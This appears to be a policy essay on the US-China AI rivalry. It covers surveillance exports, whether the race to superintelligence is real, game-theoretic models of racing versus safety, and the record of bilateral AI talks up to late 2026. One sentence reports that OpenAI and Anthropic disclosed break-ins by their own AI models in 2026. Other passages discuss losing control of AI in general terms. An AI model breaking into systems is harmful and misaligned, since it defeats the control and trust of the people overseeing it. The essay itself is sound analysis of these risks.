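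Brands, like his critics, describes a China that wants a world safe for autocracy. They disagree mainly about how Washington should respond. Brands wanted democracies to unite. Weiss and Pepinsky thought an ideological campaign would put off potential partners in Asia and make the American and Chinese governments feel less secure. If the Chinese Communist Party believes the United States wants to end its rule, it has more reason to support other autocrats, so a campaign against autocracy could produce the alliance of autocracies it was meant to prevent. Weiss and Pepinsky also warned that talk of good against evil encourages racism against Asian Americans. They saw domestic efforts to overturn elections and restrict voting as the gravest threat to American democracy.

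### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the rivalry

Xi Jinping rejected Biden's framing when they met in Bali in November 2022, saying that the "democracy versus authoritarianism" narrative was not the defining feature of today's world, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He said that China had its own style of democracy, just as the United States had an American style, and that each fitted its country's conditions.

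Foreign minister Wang Yi went further and objected to the idea of a struggle between great powers. Kulacki reports that in secretive talks with Sullivan, Wang said it was impossible to cooperate with a government that believes it must defeat China to "win the 21st century". Xi told Sullivan in Beijing in August 2024 that the two countries first had to answer the question of whether they were rivals or partners. Kulacki interprets these remarks as a rejection of the theory, popularised by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, that great powers are bound to compete for supremacy.

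Wang's argument is narrower in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official record, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). He tells the Americans not to judge China by their own history or assume that it will seek hegemony as earlier powers did. He also demands respect for China's political system and an end to American "suppression" of its technology.

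Wang returned to these points after Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026. He said the two presidents had agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that, by his account, this means respecting each country's choice of social system and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". A month later he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

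These statements serve China's interests. China has far fewer advanced chips, so it would gain from a rule against seeking absolute advantage, and if competition itself is illegitimate, so are American export controls. Wang's words are therefore weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the rivalry in private. Still, China demanded respect for its own political system in 2022, 2024 and 2026, from two very different American administrations, as we would expect from Weiss's account.

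Yan Xuetong, a leading Chinese scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University, is more willing to call the relationship a competition. In an essay available in English as MEMRI's *Renowned Chinese Academic Yan Xuetong* (2021), he wrote that Chinese leaders do not expect their ideology to spread as Western liberalism has, and that they fear Soviet-style expansion would cause a backlash and damage China's growth. When they speak of "Chinese characteristics", he wrote, they imply that other countries cannot simply copy China's system.

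But Yan did say that China would work for an ideological environment that favours its rise, and would oppose Western values. In the milder English version in Foreign Affairs, China pushes back against the idea that those values have universal appeal. In Yan's account, Americans define democracy by elections and free expression, while Chinese define it by social security and economic development. He preferred a race to a boxing match as a model for the competition, because runners want to lead without injuring each other, and he quoted Campbell and Sullivan as sharing this view. His position is close to managed competition and fairly far from Wang's.

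Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School, a former regional director of Amnesty International, also calls the idea of replicating the Chinese system fanciful. His *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, traces China's centralised and partly merit-based bureaucracy back some three thousand years. Although few governments could build such a state, any with enough money can buy Chinese surveillance cameras.

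### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of those cameras by four economists, examines whether AI and autocracy in China strengthen each other. The economists combined records of AI companies and government purchases with data on local unrest. They used 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog.

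Economists found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Protests might have died down anyway, though, or other government measures could have reduced them. To account for this, the economists used the weather, which affects how many people protest but is outside the government's control. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

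The companies that won the contracts benefited too. They went on to develop more software, for both commercial and government customers, and became more likely to export. A police contract brings in money and can give a company access to government video for training its software. Other AI companies did not seem to suffer. So repression supported innovation, which in turn made repression more effective.

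This counts against the belief, comforting to people in democracies, that autocrats must choose between control and technical progress. But the evidence is limited because news reports miss many protests, particularly in a country that censors the news, and because the study covers one technology in one country and ends before the chatbot boom. Facial recognition also improves with the kind of data that police collect, so success there does not show that political control helps anyone build frontier AI.

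The same economists studied exports of the technology in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), using data on 1,636 international AI deals that reached 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter of facial recognition, with 201 deals to the United States' 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their imports of American AI showed no such pattern, nor did their imports of other advanced technologies from China.

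Political institutions also tended to get worse in the countries that bought the cameras during unrest. That does not prove that the cameras were responsible, because a ruler who is already dismantling a democracy has good reasons to buy surveillance equipment. The timing suggests that buyers' demand drives the sales. Brands is therefore right that Chinese technology goes to governments that can use it to stay in power, and Weiss and Pepinsky can still be right that China has no plan to make those governments resemble its own. China's motives may make little difference to the people living under those governments.

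### What foreign publics think

A competition between models also depends on how people in other countries see the competitors. In the 2025 Democracy Perception Index, an annual poll for the Alliance of Democracies foundation, the net rating of the United States across about 100 countries was minus 5, meaning that more people viewed it negatively than positively. It had been plus 22 a year earlier. China's net rating was plus 14. The Pew Research Center's results for China that year were less favourable, with a median of 36 percent across 25 countries viewing it favourably and 54 percent unfavourably.

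The polls probably differ largely because the larger one included many more developing countries. Neither result shows what people think of a political system. The 27-point fall for the United States between 2024 and 2025 looks like a reaction to its new president's policies, since its constitution had not changed. People can also like China for its cheap phones or its loans without wanting to live under its government. To test Sullivan's idea properly, pollsters would have to ask people which system they want for their own country, and whether success in technology changed their minds.

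### What can a lead in AI prove about a political system?

Even if one country pulled clearly ahead, it would be hard to credit its form of government. The two leading countries also differ in wealth, history and much else, and two cases are too few to isolate the effect of elections or one-party rule. The link looks weaker when other countries are included, because democracies such as Japan, Germany and India trail both leaders, as do autocracies such as Russia and Iran. A large population isn't enough either, since India has about as many people as China.

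Private companies develop most of the technology in both countries. Bequelin recalls that China's first private computer company, founded in 1984, quickly beat earlier state-led efforts to write software that could handle Chinese characters. But a Chinese founder can grow rich and still lack the protection that courts give an American one. In 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, the finance company linked to Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, who then spent about five years out of public view.

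Money, talent and chips could also explain who leads. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Bequelin notes that China's income per head is about a sixth of America's, so Chinese AI companies have poorer customers at home, and they have limited access to rich Western markets.

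The two countries are much more equal as sources of talent. In 2022, 28 percent of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26 percent from China, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Those figures are old by AI standards, but they show that opposite political systems can educate top scientists in similar numbers.

Some of these rival explanations may themselves depend on politics. If researchers and investors prefer countries with free speech and independent courts, then America's advantage in talent and capital is partly an effect of its political system, and it would be a mistake to exclude it when comparing the two systems. But China lacks the best chips partly because the United States refuses to sell them, so an American lead that depends on those chips doesn't show which system is better at developing AI.

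People on both sides claim the credit anyway. OpenAI told the Trump administration that the right policies would help AI "built on democratic principles" prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. After DeepSeek's success in late 2024, a popular Chinese post praised the company as proof that American containment could not stop open innovation. Openness is usually considered a democratic virtue, but DeepSeek's Chinese admirers were claiming it for China.

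A country's politics probably influence what kind of AI it builds more than how good that AI is. Local officials in China wanted to prevent protests, and Chinese companies became very good at recognising faces. Bequelin thinks even this difference is fading, because American police also use facial recognition and the government can obtain the data that companies collect. He calls it increasingly a difference of proportion rather than kind. His own description of Xinjiang makes that hard to accept. There, by some estimates, the state has detained up to a tenth of the non-Han population, and it has used an algorithm to help sort people for prison or indoctrination. Americans can challenge surveillance in court, in the press and at elections. Bequelin is more convincing when he says that democracies are not immune, and that AI from a free country can also have authoritarian effects.

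### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, raises a more basic objection in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), and he sees only one. He disputes the stronger version of the story, in which both countries are rushing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) because whoever has it first will dominate the world permanently.

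An article by one of his co-authors in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, contains much of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The strongest evidence is that the state has made no concerted move to pool the country's scarce compute, as a government bent on reaching AGI first would probably have to do.

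Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He believes that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world, which would mean that building ever larger chatbots won't produce it.

Transformer then shows who gained from the story in the United States. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite competition with it to argue for policies ranging from support for data centres to looser copyright rules.

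A company can profit from a claim that is true, so this history is only a reason to check the claim. Transformer has its own connection to this history, because its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that, by its account, helped persuade the Biden administration that a race was on.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* largely supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In it, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They judge that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Trump's officials disagree about the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House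 adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, while David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

Others find the argument too dependent on official Chinese plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and American companies also took up that aim before their government did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI in time, which would make its calm at that point a poor guide to its later behaviour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* accepts much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case but lists signs that both governments were taking more interest by 2025. China had announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and had reportedly warned its leading AI experts not to travel to the United States. The Qiushi essay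 of November 2026, which warned of an intelligence explosion, shows that the Party's own theorists now take the idea seriously, although they presented it as a danger rather than a prize.

The United States and China compete for customers, chips and military advantage whether or not superintelligence is near, and China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that people who see AI as a normal but strategically important technology will find reasons to take at least some of the same actions as those who expect superintelligence. But in ordinary technological competition, unlike in a race to superintelligence, a country can come second and still do well, and, as Sullivan also says, there is no finish line. An article in Lawfare makes the same objection to the American AI Action Plan, which compares the contest to the space race.

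Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that the story could come true, as do Rendall and colleagues. If Chinese leaders hear for long enough that the United States means to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate them, they may decide they have to race too. It would be hard to prove that American talk caused this, because China had its own reasons for wanting to lead in AI and announced that aim before most of the lobbying that Transformer describes.

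## How could rivalry make safety cooperation harder, or easier?

Governments act on what they believe about a rival, so even an exaggerated account of a race can change what they do about safety. Rivalry gives each country reasons to hurry, hide its mistakes and refuse agreements, but also some reasons to be careful.

### What pushes rivals apart

Safety testing takes staff, time and compute that a developer could otherwise use to make its AI more capable. If coming first brings a lasting advantage, a careful country may lose out to a careless one. Each country then has reason to hurry, because it expects the other to hurry too.

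In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this fear in people playing a game. About 340 participants played in pairs, choosing in each round between "safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and expected people's general attitude to risk to matter, but the results supported neither prediction.

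In a further exploratory analysis of the data, players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and chose it less often when ahead. The evidence for copying the opponent is stronger, because the effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. An important difference from AI competition is that the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both countries.

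A government may also worry about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. If a joint safety project made both countries' AI more reliable but helped China slightly more, an American government that looked only at its own benefit would accept. One that expected to face Chinese AI in a war over Taiwan might refuse, because greater reliability would also improve China's weapons. This worry should be weaker for projects that only prevent accidents, such as a hotline.

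Mistrust can cause a race even between governments that would both prefer to be careful. Scholars of international relations call the wider problem a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. AI makes this worse because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how each government justifies its reluctance to accept limits on AI. American officials reject a global pause or strict caps because, they say, authoritarian competitors would ignore them. China endorses general principles but warns against any framework that might contain its progress in AI.

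Pride comes most directly from competition between political models. If people judge a political system by its results, a serious AI accident counts against the whole system, and the government has a reason to hide it from its rival, the country that most needs the warning. Pride also makes it awkward to credit the rival with good rules. In January 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his executive order without asking whether China would do the same to its own, which Sacks said it obviously wouldn't. China already had binding rules for chatbots.

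Pride plausibly makes governments less willing to admit failures, though its effect is hard to separate from other motives. China covered up the first Covid outbreak, but governments also hide failures to avoid blame at home, even without a rival. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their AI models in 2026. Private companies may find such admissions easier than a government that has presented its AI as proof of national success.

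### What pulls them together

No country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI system that can do damage across borders. Rendall and colleagues conclude that every state has an interest in sharing solutions to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue the goals people intend. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little too favourable, because a method that makes AI follow instructions better may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a permissive action link doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

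Both governments also want other countries to see them as responsible. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony and urged states not to use AI to seek military hegemony. A government that talks this way finds it harder to stay away from a summit on AI safety, but it can attend without giving up much. Abiri notes that the only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain is to meet again.

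Safety can also help a country sell its technology. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan says America should offer the world technology with high safety standards, transparent financing and respect for privacy. He wants Washington to lead in developing standard pre-release tests for AI systems. He argues that "uncertainty breeds caution", so companies and governments will adopt AI faster once they trust it. This is his reply to people who say that attention to risk holds the United States back against China.

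Competition for customers in other countries could make AI safer without any agreement between the United States and China. If buyers in Brazil or Kenya asked for test results, companies from both countries would have to supply them. But buyers can notice a chatbot leaking customer data much more easily than they can tell that its successor might escape human control, and companies will improve what their customers notice. The market therefore does least to reduce dangers like loss of control, which most need cooperation.

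### A worked illustration

A simple game shows how these pressures combine. Two countries each choose to be careful or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's payoffs, using made-up numbers for illustration. The other country's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

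Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. Care then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A country that prefers joint care to every other outcome can therefore still race if it thinks its rival has only an even chance of being careful.

Now add relative gains. Suppose each country values its own payoff minus *k* times its rival's, so that a higher *k* means it minds the rival's success more. Joint care is now worth 4 − 4*k*, joint racing 2 − 2*k*, racing alone 3, and being the only careful one −3*k*. The averages become:

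- Care: *p*(4 − 4*k*) − 3*k*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − *kp* − 3*k*
- Racing: 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(2 − 2*k*) = *p* + 2 − 2*k* + 2*kp*

Care is at least as good when 3*p*(1 − *k*) ≥ 2 + *k*, which gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ (2 + *k*) / (3(1 − *k*))

The level of trust needed to make care the better choice is 2/3 at *k* = 0, as before. It rises to about 0.78 at *k* = 0.1, so a country with a mild dislike of its rival's success needs a good deal more trust. It reaches 1 at *k* = 0.25, and above that, racing is better even against a rival who is certain to be careful. Yet both countries still prefer joint care to joint racing for any *k* below 1, because 4 − 4*k* stays above 2 − 2*k*.

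The remedy depends on whether the two countries are below or above 0.25. Below it, they lack trust, and talks or visible restraint can fix that by raising *p*. Above it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone doesn't help because each would take advantage of a careful rival. They would need an agreement that penalizes cheating and a way to detect it.

Shared danger also changes the payoffs. Suppose any racing, by one side or both, lowers each country's expected payoff by 3 points. At *k* = 0, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. But if a country is sure its rival will race, racing still beats care by 2 points, because it faces the shared danger either way. A common threat therefore encourages care only if each side thinks the other might be careful too.

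*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. Under standard investment theory, competitors should wait when mistakes would be very damaging. But in this paper's game, players race however large the catastrophe would be and deploy their AI as if there were no risk. In the illustration above, the size of the danger stops affecting the decision to race only when neither side expects the other to hold back.

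### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out an early and influential formal theory of an AI race. In it, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

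The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If it works, the winning team gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A disaster gives everyone 0. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1. Enmity works much like *k* in the illustration, since both measure how much one side minds the other doing well.

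The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, but when μ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, all teams choose full safety.

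Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

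Less enmity between teams always means less danger. More teams usually mean more danger, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When every team's capability is public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

That is a weak argument against letting rivals inspect each other's laboratories, because the information in this game concerns how capable the teams are, not how careful, and the teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and they warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build. Their game also has one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter, but with China a few months behind the United States, a careless follower could cause a disaster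 too.

A more recent calculation, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), follows three competing companies from the point where AI can do the work of AI programmers to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule on how much compute goes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate how the pressures work and are not predictions.

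If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gains much less safety than it would from a common rule. The same could be true of a country that holds back alone, although Gan's calculation does not cover governments. Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every laboratory published all its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. China's open-weight AI models provide some of this openness, but releases come late and companies keep part of their research private.

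### China as an argument against safety rules at home

A government has to be willing to accept rules on AI before it can offer a rival common rules. In the United States, opponents of regulation often say that it would help China. Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing by saying that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended with the same argument, but the ban did not become law. Abiri calls this idea of winning first and fixing problems later the "Regulation Sacrifice".

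In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate committee that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries who do not share America's values. But in September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk. President Trump played the idea down. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

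On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

Amodei set out a more detailed plan in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger AI model help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

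Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026). He meant that large companies were trying to get rules that suited them. That objection does not depend on fear of China. The China argument matters most for the waiting period. With China only months behind, one wait of two or three months would use up part of the American lead, and several could use up all of it unless China slowed down as well. Amodei's plan is therefore easier to defend in the United States if Beijing accepts something similar.

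Chinese officials face similar competitive pressure. Abiri notes that China's final 2023 chatbot rules dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept its security assessments and content controls. Some scholars read this as an attempt to help Chinese companies compete. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, since Beijing deliberates in private and an ordinary desire for economic growth could explain the change just as well.

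Neither the Chinese nor the American public strongly favors common rules. In a survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Talk of a race might explain the difference, but the survey compared countries and did not test how hearing such talk affects people's views. Wherever they lived, people who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety than about innovation.

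### Is it worth giving up safety rules for speed?

Abiri argues that even if there is a race, dropping safety rules would make a country more secure only if its lead lasted, the rules had been slowing developers noticeably, and being first added more security than the neglected dangers took away. He rejects all three assumptions.

On the first, he cites a popular ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Ideas spread through published research, leaks and people who change jobs. But the United States was still months ahead in late 2026. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If it doesn't, the rival will soon catch up, and the country that gave up its safety rules will have gained little by doing so.

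His evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. British regulators let financial companies try out products under supervision, which cut the time to approval by 40 percent. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave it more resources and set deadlines. These cases show that a well-run regulator can be quick, but not that having rules is faster than having none.

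One of Abiri's own AI examples counts against his argument. Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months while they assessed its security. The case shows, as he says, that China is no "wild west", but the delay was nearly as long as China's average lag behind the frontier. He adds that most leading Chinese AI models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, so the delay may have been long because the process was new.

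Abiri's third point is the most persuasive. An AI model without safeguards can help an attacker in any country, including the one that built it, and a rival can steal or copy it. People who favour speed answer that democracies must develop the technology first to build in good values. Abiri replies that without strong security, developing it first only means losing control of it first. But his argument has a gap, because American rules cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally dangerous open-weight AI model. That is a reason to want common rules, and it also explains why rules in one country alone can seem not worth their drawbacks.

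Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a "triple risk": the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI, in which case neither country wins.

War could start because both sides hand more military decisions to AI, or because neither can judge the other's strength and both expect to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this last possibility, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they fear that competition over AI could worsen the dangers of a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

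A race raises the risk of losing control of AI because it leaves less time for safety research and makes joint work on it harder. It also encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can point out mistakes. If several groups are close to superintelligence, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the danger of losing control of AI as an argument for racing. He wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to spend extra time on safety, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The theory from Oxford partly supports him. When all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a team that is further ahead can be more careful.

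But racing only produces a large lead if the rival doesn't speed up too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who also wrote the "triple risk" paper with Rendall, argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the rival probably would. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does. The two authors think these supporters overestimate the prize and underestimate the danger to the racer.

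Aschenbrenner's plan also requires political luck. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to refrain from a preventive attack and then accept American terms, and that Washington would have to use its lead to work on safety. They doubt that the Trump administration would do so. Their own case also has a weakness, because it relies on public evidence that China is not racing. If China were racing in secret, American restraint would be riskier than they suppose.

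### How the answer depends on what AI becomes

Many of these disagreements stem from different expectations about the future of the technology. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) sort them with three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it level off for a long time? Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using and copying what others invent? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

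| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What it means for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | An agreement on restraint matters most, but would be fragile |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | The United States can slow down on its own |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Fear of AI spreading to rogue states and armed groups makes a deal more viable |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Holding back looks more attractive, but China might race in secret |
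| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Misuse matters more than loss of control |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Washington has time to work on safety and accountability |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Each side tries to spread its products first |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | The contest resembles the earlier one over 5G telecoms |

People in this debate often assume different worlds. Aschenbrenner's plan fits World 1, where a lead is decisive and hard to take away. Abiri's argument is strongest where catching up is easy. Rendall and colleagues write mainly about Worlds 2 and 4, where superintelligence is possible but China is not yet trying to build it first. Someone who expects AI progress to level off can reasonably think all of them are worrying about the wrong thing, and care more about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

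World 1 has the greatest need for cooperation and also the strongest temptation to cheat. In the worked illustration, if racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, racing would be the better choice even against a rival who was certain to be careful. If there were also a shared loss of 3 points whenever anyone raced, being careful would become the better choice again once the chance that the rival is careful reached one half. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether leaders see superintelligence mainly as a prize or, as the Qiushi essay does, mainly as a danger.

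Sullivan and Feldman believe a deal might be easier in World 3, where breakthroughs spread quickly, than in World 1, although China is racing in both. In World 3, neither country could expect to keep a breakthrough to itself for long, and both would have to fear that terrorists or a rogue state would get hold of it. Chip controls would lose much of their value, and they would become useless if China had its own supply of good chips.

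One world can also turn into another, because each country's choices affect the other's. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably start racing "overnight". Worlds 2 and 4, where the United States can most safely slow down, might then last only until the American lead became obvious to Beijing.

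## What have the two governments agreed on AI safety?

American and Chinese officials have been discussing the risks of AI since 2023, without agreeing on how powerful it will become or who is racing whom. By early December 2026 they had held two known rounds of official talks on AI, and their presidents had discussed it at five meetings. The written results are one sentence on nuclear weapons, a plan for regular dialogue and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. Officials have described further understandings in speeches and interviews, but these are much easier to drop than published commitments, so the table lists them separately.

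| Meeting | Put in writing | Only said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | A decision to hold talks on AI risks | Nothing further |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts, no joint text | Officials had identified areas of risk that needed more work |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further |
| Beijing, May 2026 | By China: an agreement to hold a dialogue. By the United States: nothing on AI | A "protocol" to keep AI models away from terrorists and other non-state groups |
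| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The two sides would prevent misuse together and exchange testing methods |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By China: AI should always stay under human control | "Guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

### Geneva, May 2024

In California in November 2023, Biden and Xi announced talks on AI but agreed on nothing about AI itself. Their officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes who took part and what they wanted.

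The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, including its misuse by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, although other agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and two other ministries supported it.

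That choice suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady its relations with the United States, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans came mainly to discuss AI. The Chinese delegation also protested against American limits on chip sales.

The two sides issued no joint statement and started no common project. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The newsletter Geopolitechs described it at the time as a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but later gave the two governments some credit for sitting down calmly at all.

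Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, also concedes that the Geneva talks produced no significant results. He still thinks they were an important step because the officials identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. He doesn't name those areas, and he has some reason to judge the talks generously, since his own staff helped lead them. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

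### One sentence on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this the first substantive joint statement by the two presidents on the national-security risks of AI.

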